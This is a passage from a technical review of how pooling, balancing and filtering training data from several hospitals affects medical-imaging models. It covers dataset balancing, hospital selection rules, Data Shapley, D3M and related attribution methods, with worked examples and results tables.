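Pooling datasets can also make little difference. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina, using three public datasets in which between 26% and 56% of the images showed the disease. Networks trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.913 on new images from that dataset and 0.702 on the other two. Networks trained on two datasets averaged 0.695 on the third. Adjusting the images' colours to match a reference raised the average of the networks trained on one dataset from 0.702 to 0.755 on the other two.

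This result shows that training on two sources is not reliably better than training on one, even when the model is tested on a dataset that supplied no training images. Each of these datasets has fewer than 750 images, so the result is weak evidence about pooling data from many large hospitals. It also doesn't show whether a shortcut was responsible.

For patient records, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that training on several institutions' data improved results only modestly over training on one institution's complete data. The benefit was clearest where local data was limited. This fits the trade-off in the X-ray experiments, since a hospital with few patients has more to gain from extra examples.

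The case against pooling applies mainly to labelled data. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a network pretrained on unlabelled X-rays from two sites, with a pneumonia classifier trained on labels from one site. Multi-site pretraining raised AUROC at a held-out site by about 0.095. Reducing the site information in the network's features helped further, but not reliably. A developer could therefore pretrain on every hospital's images and still choose which hospitals' labels to use.

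### How well balancing works

Compton and colleagues repeated their experiment with balanced data. For each pair of hospitals, they removed healthy images from the one with the lower disease rate until the rates matched, as in the two-hospital example. The table gives the share of comparisons in which adding each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy relative to training on the base hospital alone. Each row covers 27 comparisons.

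| Added dataset | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 11% |
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |

Across all 108 comparisons, these percentages amount to 47 declines without balancing and 21 with it, so balancing prevents more than half of the declines.

Balancing is less convincing as a reason to add a hospital. Of the 47 comparisons in which pooling had done harm, balanced data did better than unbalanced data in 45, but better than the base hospital alone in only 33. In the other 14, the developer would have done at least as well without the second hospital. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons in which pooling had already helped.

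Lost data accounts for part of that damage. When the researchers held the size of the training set fixed, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of all comparisons, down from about a quarter. Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were far apart, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. Predictions of balancing's effect based on the disease and the size of the gap between the rates correlated at 0.74 with the actual effect.

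Removing healthy images equalises the disease rates at the hospitals, but it also makes the disease more common in the training data as a whole. In the two-hospital example, the overall rate rises from 37.5% to 70%, which by itself would lead a model to miss fewer sick patients. Fixing the size of the dataset does not separate the two effects. A suitable control would remove 929 healthy images from the two hospitals in proportion to how many each has, leaving 77 at A and 244 at B. The overall disease rate would again be 70%, but the rate would be 90% at A and 17% at B. If balancing did better than this control, the gain would come from removing the link between hospital and disease.

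The results might also differ with other training choices. Compton and colleagues decided when to stop training using a measure that ignores the hospital, and they note that using worst-group accuracy instead might have improved the pooled models. They did not test reweighting. Because the results are mixed, a developer with labelled validation images from both hospitals would do well to train one model on a single hospital's data, one on the pooled data and one on the balanced pool, then compare their performance on each group.

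### Why balancing can fail

Balancing makes the label and the hospital independent across the dataset as a whole. They can still be related among images that look alike, and a model predicts from the image alone.

Suppose a disease adds one unit of haze to an X-ray and hospital A's scanner also adds one unit. The training data is balanced, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

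| Haze | Patients with this much haze |
|---|---|
| 0 | Healthy at B |
| 1 | Diseased at B and healthy at A |
| 2 | Diseased at A |

When the haze is 1, half of the patients are sick, so a model can do no better than estimate a 50% chance of disease. Depending on the cut-off, it will be wrong about every sick patient at B or every healthy patient at A. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore zero, even though the hospital alone doesn't predict the disease. If each image were also clearly marked with its hospital, the model could subtract the scanner's haze and get every patient right. So after balancing, a hospital signature can be less harmful when the model reads it perfectly than when it reads it imperfectly.

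Compton and colleagues found weak evidence for this theory in their own results, though it comes from only one of the nine labels. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The hospital was also hardest to predict from the features of the atelectasis models, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for the others.

The theory comes from Puli and colleagues. In their simplest example, an image consists of two measurements, x₁ = y − z and x₂ = y + z, each with some random noise, where y is the label and z is the nuisance, such as the effect of a scanner. Adding the measurements cancels z and leaves 2y. But if x₂ is less noisy than x₁, a model trained on balanced data will give x₂ more weight to reduce its training error, so z no longer cancels. If z and y later become related, the model's predictions will be systematically off.

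Their remedy adds a second requirement to balancing. The model must use features r(X) such that, once they are known, the nuisance carries no further information about the label:

Y ⊥ Z | r(X)

In the example, x₁ + x₂ satisfies this requirement, but x₂ alone does not. Puli and colleagues enforced it with a penalty during training and combined the penalty with reweighting. On the mixture of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images, this raised accuracy under the reversed link from 37% to 61%. The method treated the border of each X-ray, outside the lungs, as the nuisance instead of using the hospital's name, so it could also pick up differences between scanners within a hospital.

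Schrouff and colleagues worked out when balancing alone is enough. They divide an image into the signs of the label that have no connection with Z, and everything else. If two conditions hold in the original data, a model that fits the balanced data as well as possible will perform equally well however the link between label and hospital changes:

- Among patients with the same label, the signs of disease do not depend on the hospital.
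- Among patients at the same hospital, the rest of the image is unrelated to the label and to the signs of disease.

One experiment examined what happens when the second condition fails. Neural networks were trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, using images with a coloured strip that could serve as a shortcut. They were then tested on images in which the colour was unrelated to the digit.

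| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the label | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Balanced, but a second cue is still linked to the label | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Balanced, but the colour depends on both the label and the shortcut attribute | 0.672 | 0.000 |

The last row is another form of the haze problem. The second cue in the row above is a realistic worry for hospitals. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, Mount Sinai's two departments used different machines and had different pneumonia rates. Matching Mount Sinai's overall pneumonia rate to the NIH's would not remove that link between machine and disease.

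The two failures also need different treatment. Schrouff and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes a model's predictions to be independent of the shortcut among images with the same label. The penalty markedly improved worst-group accuracy in the last case, but reduced it to chance when a second cue was present. Developers therefore need some idea of how the disease, the hospital and the image are related before they add another remedy to balancing.

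### Choosing which hospitals to add

When several hospitals offer data, a developer also has to decide which ones to accept. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) propose a rule for this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. They tested it on patient records, not images, using the eICU database of stays in American intensive-care units. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing from each of the 12 hospitals with the most usable stays.

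The effect of adding a hospital's data varied widely between target hospitals. Data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which more examples reduce a model's error, but examples from a hospital unlike the target make the training data less similar to the target's patients.

Their rule is to add the hospitals most similar to the target. To measure similarity, they train a simple classifier on both patient data and outcomes to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target's. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that the candidate's records came from the candidate. It is about 0.5 if the two hospitals are indistinguishable and close to 1 if they are very different.

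Across pairs of hospitals, the score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other. This correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates were not significant predictors.

For hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data scored 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same amount of data from a mixture of all the other hospitals left the score unchanged. The rule also worked for hospital 443, the other target examined in detail, although one neural network improved slightly even with the three least similar hospitals. The effect on patient subgroups was inconsistent, probably because the subgroups were small. With the three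 most similar hospitals added, accuracy on the worst-served subgroup rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199.

The rule may not work for medical images. A network can tell almost any two chest X-ray datasets apart, so a powerful classifier would score every candidate near 1, making them hard to rank. A weaker classifier or coarser features might avoid this. Researchers could use Camelyon17 to test source selection on images. The rule also requires data from the target, so it cannot be used for an unseen hospital.

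Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, asked whether such rules predict which patients will benefit. They too used intensive-care records rather than images, taking them from eICU and from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. They grouped patients by race, regardless of outcome. For each eICU hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 stays, added data from another hospital and measured the change in accuracy for each subgroup.

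They examined three plausible ways to choose a source for a given subgroup:

- the hospital where the subgroup makes up the largest share of patients
- the hospital with the most patients from the subgroup
- the hospital whose patients from the subgroup are most similar to the target's, by the score from *The Data Addition Dilemma*

None of them reliably predicted the gains. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

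Noise may explain some of these failures. Hospital 199, for example, had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven. With so few patients, even a good rule could appear useless. The study is stronger evidence that these rules need checking before use than that they are worthless.

One quantity did track the changes. Tan and colleagues define the mean discrepancy as the gap between the share of patients a model predicts will die and the share who do. It limits how accurate the model can be:

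mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy

When adding a hospital narrowed the gap between predicted and actual death rates for a minority subgroup, accuracy for that subgroup tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 20% of a subgroup when 8% die must be wrong about at least 12% of the patients. Developers can't use the gap to screen hospitals in advance, because they have to train a model with each candidate and test it on labelled patients from the target. As in the X-ray experiments, though, a mismatch in outcome rates is a warning sign.

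Tan and colleagues also compared the choice of source with recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed rates. For Black patients, the best added source raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and the worst lowered it by 4.1. After recalibration, the model trained with the worst source was still 5.9 points down, so recalibration did not make up for a bad choice. The 4.2-point gain is an upper limit because the researchers picked the best source after seeing the results.

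### When balance matters

Balancing reduces the amount of training data, so it would help to know in advance which attributes are worth balancing. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by pretraining a model, then fine-tuning it on datasets of a fixed size in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Their medical tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR and classifying skin lesions in HAM10000, a collection of skin images.

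For some attributes, the mix of fine-tuning data made no difference. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images came from them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. The usual explanations did not account for these differences, since subgroups that were rare in pretraining, or on which the model did badly at first, did not consistently benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

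Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how far apart the subgroups are in the pretrained model's internal features. They compare patients with the same label, such as men and women with fluid around the lungs. They measure the separation with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 if the two subgroups' features have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap.

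Suppose the distance is at most ε for both labels, and two versions of the model differ only in how their final layer was fine-tuned. Then for any subgroup a,

|accuracy₁(a) − accuracy₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy₁ − accuracy₂|

With ε = 0.03 and overall accuracies one point apart, changing the mixture can alter a subgroup's accuracy by at most seven points. If the features barely distinguish the subgroups, training the final layer on an image from either one has much the same effect.

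The inequality requires the subgroups to have the same disease rate, or accuracy to be measured with equal weight on diseased and healthy patients. In a population where half the patients are sick, a model that calls everyone sick and a model that calls everyone healthy are both 50% accurate. At a hospital where 90% are sick, the first is 90% accurate and the second 10%, however similar the images are. Differences in disease rates can therefore affect accuracy even when the distance is small.

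In the experiments, a larger distance between subgroups went with greater sensitivity to the mixture, including when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. Image attributes, such as the angle of an X-ray, separated the subgroups more than age, sex or ethnicity did. The pattern held for two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing the fine-tuning data by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

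To test whether the separation was a cause of sensitivity to the mixture, Alloula and colleagues added a term to pretraining that reduced the distance by about 13%. The slope measuring that sensitivity then fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This is the expected direction, but the slope was already so small that the result is only preliminary support.

The practical advantage for developers is that they can measure the distance before fine-tuning. Chest X-ray models separate hospitals almost perfectly, so the theory suggests that the mix of hospitals deserves more attention than the mix of ages. However, these experiments varied how much training data came from each subgroup. The main purpose of balancing hospitals is to remove a link between subgroup and disease, which the experiments were not designed to test.

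Even when the mixture matters, it may not need to be exactly balanced. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a mathematical model in which an image has one feature that reflects the label and another that reflects a shortcut. In the symmetrical case, where half the images are diseased and the shortcut is equally reliable for both labels, the accuracy on each group is

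images that fit the shortcut: Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

counterexamples: Φ((m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the two features show the label and the shortcut, τ is the weight the model gives the shortcut relative to the label feature, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On balanced data the best model has τ = 0 and ignores the shortcut. As the shortcut becomes more reliable in training, τ grows, which helps the images that fit and hurts the counterexamples. Solving the equations with m₁ = m₂ = 2 gives these results:

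| Training images that fit the shortcut | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 65% | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| 82.5% | 0.900 | 0.841 |

Pan and colleagues computed the average accuracy for a grid of 49³ mixtures with the same settings, and the best tenth all reached at least 0.918. So thousands of unbalanced mixtures come within 0.3 points of the balanced one. The average slightly overstates how well they perform, though. In the 65% row, accuracy falls by 0.3 points on average but by 2.5 points in the worst group.

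They then trained real networks on 343 mixtures of each of four datasets (birds, cars, celebrities' faces and online comments). Many unbalanced mixtures again matched the balanced one, and some did better. In the theory, no mixture can beat the balanced one, because the test groups are equal in size and the best model ignores the shortcut. A few of the 343 mixtures would probably come out ahead by chance, so the mixtures that did better are weaker evidence than those that matched it.

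The same equations can also be used to find which change in the mixture would raise average accuracy fastest, which is not always a step towards balance. On one version of the bird dataset, repeating images to reach the mixture calculated from the equations gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.541, compared with 0.366 for repeating them to reach exact balance. The paper also reports a gain for undersampling, but its figures for ordinary undersampling cannot be right as printed, because the average accuracy over groups (0.777) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (0.837).

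For the two hospitals with disease rates of 70% and 5%, these findings suggest that a developer might stop before exact balance. If the developer kept 200 of B's healthy images instead of 21, the rule "diseased if from A" would be correct for 72% of the images, compared with 60% for calling every image diseased. The shortcut would be weaker than in the full pool, and the model would have 179 more healthy patients to learn from. Pan and colleagues did not test medical images, so developers have to find the best stopping point for hospitals by experiment. Undersampling also keeps a random selection of B's healthy patients, whereas image-level removal tries to identify the harmful images.

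## The case for removing individual images

Supporters of image-level removal argue that images in the same group can affect a model very differently. Among the 950 patients labelled healthy at hospital B in the earlier example, one X-ray may be clear and help the model recognise healthy lungs anywhere. Another may show a pneumonia that the labelling program missed. A filter that could tell these images apart would delete less data than undersampling and keep more of the useful images.

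To build such a filter, a developer needs an attribution score for every training image. A leave-one-out test computes this score by training the model with and without the image and comparing the results. The test fails when images are redundant. If two near-identical X-rays have the same wrong label, the model can still learn the error from one after the other is deleted, so both look harmless.

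### Data Shapley values

Data Shapley values reduce this problem by measuring an image's effect on training sets of every size, not only on the full one. They use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give the standard version. In a training set of n images, the value of image i is

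φᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ [average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S of k − 1 other images]

where k runs from 1 to n, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set S, usually its accuracy on validation images. We can get the same number by putting the images in a random order, adding them to the training set one at a time, and crediting each image with the change in accuracy when it arrives. An image's value is its average credit over all possible orders.

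Suppose there are three training images, and the third has the wrong label.

| Training images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Image 1 or image 2 | 70% |
| Image 3 | 40% |
| Images 1 and 2 | 80% |
| Image 3 and one of the others | 60% |
| All three | 75% |

Image 3 lowers accuracy by 10 points when it is added first or second and by 5 points when it is added last. Each position is equally likely, so its average value is −8.3 points. Images 1 and 2 are each worth +16.7. The three values add up to 25 points, the whole gain from training. Deleting image 3 raises accuracy from 75% to 80%.

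Nobody can calculate exact values this way for a real dataset, because 2,000 images have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. Truncated Monte Carlo sampling approximates the values by drawing random orders of the images. For each order, it adds the images one at a time and stops when another image would barely change the accuracy. The remaining images in that order get a credit of zero. An image's estimated value is its average credit over the sampled orders. Even so, a single order can require up to 2,000 rounds of training, so researchers usually calculate the values with a very simple model.

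### Data Shapley on chest X-rays

In *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) tested the approach on pneumonia detection. They used 2,000 training images from ChestX-ray14, 200 of them labeled as pneumonia, along with 500 validation images and 610 test images. A pretrained network, CheXNet, turned each image into 1,024 numbers. For each calculation, they retrained a logistic regression, which classifies an image using a weighted sum of those numbers.

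Most values were close to zero, and 41.5% were negative. Tang and colleagues then deleted training images in order of value, retraining the model after each 1% was removed. Deleting the lowest-value images first improved accuracy on the test images, while deleting the highest-value images first reduced it. Deleting images by leave-one-out score had little effect on accuracy. Random deletion also had little effect, so the improvement came from the choice of images and not from the smaller dataset.

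Three radiologists relabelled 300 of the training images without seeing the original labels or the values. The table compares their majority verdicts with the dataset's labels.

| | 100 lowest-value images | 100 highest-value images | 100 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumonia in the dataset | 13 | 100 | 5 |
| Wrongly labelled pneumonia | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly labelled no pneumonia | 52 | 0 | 16 |
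| All wrong labels | 65 | 22 | 20 |

Low values clearly picked out label errors, but a mislabelled image was not always harmful. All 22 mislabelled images in the high-value set showed some abnormality, and 10 showed an opacity of the kind that often indicates pneumonia. The training set had so few true cases that the model could still learn something from these images.

The study is weaker evidence about the deep networks that hospitals would use. Deleting an image changed the logistic regression but not the 1,024 CheXNet features it took as input. CheXNet had been developed on ChestX-ray14, so a deleted image may still have influenced those features. A deep network retrained on the filtered data would learn new features, and the benefit of filtering could be larger or smaller.

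Differences in disease rates also complicate the result. Pneumonia made up 10% of the training labels but about half of the validation and test labels, which helps explain why the 100 most valuable images were all labelled pneumonia. Deleting the 100 least valuable images barely changes the pneumonia rate in the training set (187 of 1,900), so a change in balance can't explain a gain at that point. Further deletions probably raise the rate, since they spare the most valuable pneumonia images. Deleting images at random within each label would show how much of the later gain came from better balance.

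The images also all came from the NIH, so the experiment did not test a distribution shift between hospitals. It shows that attribution scores can find wrong labels, but images that lead a model to learn a hospital shortcut are usually labeled correctly.

### When Shapley values mislead

Other experiments with data Shapley have had mixed results, and in some it did no better than random selection. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation by proving that, without assumptions about the utility function v, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can reliably identify which of two datasets would train the better model. In the worst case, the rule's probability of correctly identifying the first dataset as better and its probability of correctly identifying it as not better add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

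Redundancy is one cause, as an example adapted from their paper shows. Suppose three clinics supply images, and a model is tested equally on three diseases. In one scenario, each clinic's images show a different disease. In another, clinics 1 and 2 both supply images of the same two diseases, and clinic 3 supplies images of the third. If the model recognises exactly the diseases it has seen, every clinic's value is 1/3 in both scenarios. In the second scenario, a developer who can keep only two clinics should avoid keeping clinics 1 and 2 together, but cannot tell this from the values.

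Data Shapley works well when replacing a bad image with a good one never makes the model worse, whatever other images are in the training set. Mislabelled images usually meet this condition. Wang and colleagues prove that when it holds, a developer who keeps as many images as there are good ones does best by choosing those with the highest Data Shapley values.

Images that create a hospital shortcut don't generally meet this condition. At hospital B, healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, and their images are harmful mainly because of that imbalance. After enough of them were deleted, the rest would become useful again. A developer who deleted every image with a negative value at once could therefore delete too many. Recalculating the values after each round of deletions would reduce this risk but multiply the computation required.

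The values also depend on the validation images. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation data and found that training examples' values shrank towards zero and fewer of them stayed positive. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier and non-medical data, such as credit-card records. If medical images behave similarly, a developer who deletes every training image with a negative value would delete more of them because the validation scans were noisier.

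Retraining is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes a way to score examples while a single model trains. The method still found many poor-quality passages in a large text collection that had already been cleaned several times. An example's score depends on when the model sees it, and later examples tend to get smaller scores.

A developer can also choose a v other than average accuracy, which is poorly suited to finding shortcuts because a shortcut often raises it. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), v measures how strongly a patient's sex is associated with melanoma predictions on skin images from an image generator. The method divides responsibility for that association among the ten hospitals whose images trained the generator. A developer can apply the same idea to single images instead of whole hospitals by using a v that measures performance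 on the groups the model handles worst.

### How D3M works

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) developed a filter for that purpose in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. The standard version of D3M needs a group label, such as "sick patient at hospital B", for each validation image, but not for images in the much larger training set. It has five steps.

**1. Approximate the model with a sum.** A datamodel predicts how a network would perform on an image z if it were trained on a given set of images D. D3M uses a linear datamodel, in which each training image makes a fixed contribution:

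f(z; D) ≈ Σ τᵢ(z), summed over the images i in D

Here f is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The value of f is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%. The attribution score τᵢ(z) is the amount training image i adds to f. An image with a score of 0.1 would raise p from 50% to about 52.5%.

**2. Estimate the scores.** Training thousands of networks on different subsets would be expensive, so Jain and colleagues use the method from *TRAK* (2023). It starts with a trained network and calculates a gradient for each image, which lists how f would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. A random projection compresses this list into a much shorter one, g. The score is then

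τᵢ(z) = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ) g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

where zᵢ is training image i, pᵢ is the probability the network gives its label, and the sum covers all the training images. If the gradients of z and zᵢ point in similar directions, training on zᵢ also improves the prediction for z. If they point in opposite directions, it makes the prediction worse. The inverted matrix corrects for directions that many training images share. The last factor is small for images that the network already classifies correctly with confidence, because they contribute little to further training. The D3M paper prints this factor for z instead of zᵢ, apparently by mistake, since the logistic-regression formula behind TRAK uses the training image. Jain and colleagues average the scores over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data.

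3. For each training image, D3M averages the scores over all the validation images in a group g. The average, τᵢ(g), estimates how the training image affects the model's predictions for that group.

**4. Combine the groups.** The alignment score gives more weight to groups on which the original model does badly:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(βℓ_g) τᵢ(g) / Σ exp(βℓ_g)

Both sums run over the groups, and ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group g. The constant β controls how strongly the worst groups dominate, and Jain and colleagues set it to 1.

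D3M deletes every training image with a negative Aᵢ and trains a new model on the rest. Alternatively, a developer can try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images.

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on sick patients at hospital B and 0.2 on healthy patients there. With β = 1, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31. Two training images of healthy patients at B might have these scores:

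| | Effect on sick patients at B | Effect on healthy patients at B | Aᵢ with β = 0 | Aᵢ with β = 1 | Aᵢ with very large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.005 | −0.008 | −0.03 |
| Image 2 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.01 |

With β = 1, D3M removes image 1 and keeps image 2. With β = 0, all groups count equally and D3M keeps both images. With a very large β, only the worst group counts and D3M removes both. Undersampling would treat the two images alike because they belong to the same group.

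The sum in step 1 is also D3M's main weakness. It assumes that an image's effect stays the same whatever else is in the training set, and the hospital example shows why this can fail. The weights in step 4 come from the original model, so they don't change as deletions help the worst group. In one experiment, deleting every image with a negative score did remove slightly more images than was best.

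### D3M on faces, birds and text

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four tasks with known shortcuts. In CelebA-Age, a model judges whether a face is young or old. Most young faces in the dataset are women's and most old faces are men's. In CelebA-Blond, 94% of the people labelled blond are women. In Waterbirds, land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are correlated with contradiction.

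The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Reweighting here means showing the model all groups equally often without shrinking the dataset.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Undersampling | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
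| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

D3M greatly improved on ordinary training in every task. It also beat undersampling, though by less than two points on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds. On CelebA-Age it only matched reweighting. Accuracy rose for the worst groups without falling for the others as a whole. On Waterbirds, for example, average accuracy over the groups rose from 83.4% to 91.5%.

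The best evidence that D3M selects individual images well comes from a further test on CelebA-Age. The training set had 40,000 images that fit the shortcut and 10,000 counterexamples, so balancing it required 30,000 deletions. D3M achieved better worst-group accuracy than balancing with less than half as many deletions. Jain and colleagues also compared D3M with deleting images at random, either from the whole training set or from the majority only. Random deletion from the majority is close to the stricter control described earlier, because it also improves the balance between groups. D3M did better than both for the same number of deletions, which suggests that it mattered which images were deleted as well as which group they came from.

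Many of the deleted images had wrong labels. The images with the most negative scores included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and some apparently grey-haired people were platinum blond. Deleting all images in the five worst such categories gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 75.6% for deleting images by individual score. D3M's success may therefore come only partly from breaking the shortcut and partly from removing mislabelled images, as in the pneumonia experiment.

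D3M needs fewer labels, but this matters little when the known shortcut is the hospital, because developers normally know which hospital each image came from. They can balance or reweight the data without extra work. D3M would save more effort when the shortcut is something nobody records, such as a chest tube. A doctor could mark the tubes in a few hundred validation images instead of the whole training set.

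Those validation images still have to include enough of the worst group. Waterbirds has an unusually large supply, with 133 worst-group images for validation and only 56 for training. A hospital with that many labelled counterexamples could also train on them directly. One method does this by fitting a new final layer to balanced validation data, and it reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, slightly better than D3M.

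Auto-D3M needs no group labels because it creates the groups itself. For each class, it stacks the TRAK scores of the validation images into a matrix, with one row per validation image and one column per training image. It then finds the matrix's first principal component, which is the direction in which the rows differ most. Images far along this direction depend on different training data from the rest. Auto-D3M splits the class along this direction, putting 35% of the images in the lower-performing group, and runs D3M on the resulting groups.

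The method works only if the main difference in the scores corresponds to the shortcut. On MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues had to look through the components and choose by hand one that separated sentences with negation from those without. On ImageNet, where the shortcuts were not already known, the method found groups such as strawberries on and off a plate. Worst-group accuracy for strawberries rose from 35.6% to 50.5%, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

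### Attribution scores on medical images

No published study appears to have tested D3M on medical images. It is uncertain whether its results would carry over, because the signs of many diseases are much harder to see than a bird's background or a person's hair.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, give some reason for caution. Influence functions resemble TRAK. They estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more:

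influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

∇L is the gradient of the loss for an image, and H, the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. A positive influence means the training image makes the prediction worse.

The researchers gave 20% of the examples in one class the wrong label, trained a network and checked whether the mislabelled examples had high scores. With handwritten digits, one cut-off caught almost 90% of the mislabelled examples and only 0.4% of the others. With CheXpert X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs, the mislabelled images again tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the other images. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels.

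Three in ten is further above chance than the paper's comparison with a 20% base rate suggests, because only positive labels were altered and the share among all training images was therefore lower. Still, the result comes from only ten images for a single X-ray. Jørgensen and colleagues also calculated the Hessian only for the network's last layer, and this approximation may have contributed to the weaker result. They did not delete the suspect images and retrain, so the experiment does not show whether using scores this noisy to remove images would improve a model.

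Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViCoR*, did retrain on selected medical data. They worked with vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. The shortcut in this case is the text, since a model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. To find examples that teach the model to look at the image, they calculate the gradient for each example twice, once with the real image and once with the average image of the dataset:

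residual = gradient with the real image − gradient with the average image

A small residual means the example would train the model in much the same way without its image. ViCoR prioritises examples with a large residual that points away from the text-only gradient. It also prioritises short answers in standard medical terms and limits how many similar examples it selects.

The next table gives the average score on four outside sets of medical questions for one of the two models tested. The last two columns split the difference in score between selected and full data as the formula for the random-removal control does.

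| Training dataset | All data | Random 20% | Selected 20% | Effect of the choice | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMeX-ThinkVG | 62.27 | 61.62 | 65.47 | +3.85 | −0.65 |
| S-Chain | 62.53 | 50.40 | 63.07 | +12.67 | −12.13 |
| CXR-CounterFact | 61.63 | 62.07 | 65.29 | +3.22 | +0.44 |

The choice of examples helped in all three cases. On S-Chain, nearly all of that benefit offset the loss of data, leaving a net gain of about half a point. These results show that gradient-based selection can work in medicine with large networks, but not that it can remove a hospital shortcut. An example can depend heavily on its image because of a scanner's texture, and ViCoR might then keep it.

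### Unusual images and representative samples

Other medical filters rely on how images look rather than on their estimated effect on a model. *MedShift* (Guo, Gichoya and colleagues, 2021) identifies images at one hospital that are unlike those at another. The hospital with the original data trains an anomaly detector for each class of image. The detector learns to reconstruct that hospital's images, and another network learns to tell the real images from the reconstructions. An image gets a high anomaly score if the detector reconstructs it badly or that network classifies it as abnormal. The second hospital can run the detectors on its own images, so neither hospital has to share patient data. MedShift then groups the images in each class by anomaly score.

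In one experiment, the detectors learned from bone X-rays at Emory and scored 21,471 from Stanford. The high-scoring images had more noise, lower quality and unusual positioning. Guo and colleagues also trained a network at Emory to recognise which of seven body parts an X-ray showed. As they dropped the most anomalous groups of Stanford images, the network's weighted average AUROC on the remaining images rose from 0.915 to 0.971, by which point only 4,257 images were left.

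Guo and colleagues dropped images from the external test set, not from the training set. The network's accuracy on the Stanford images rose from 60% to 73%, but this is not evidence that filtering makes a model more robust, because the network never changed. It was right on only about 57% of the dropped images, and a hospital would still have to deal with the patients in those images.

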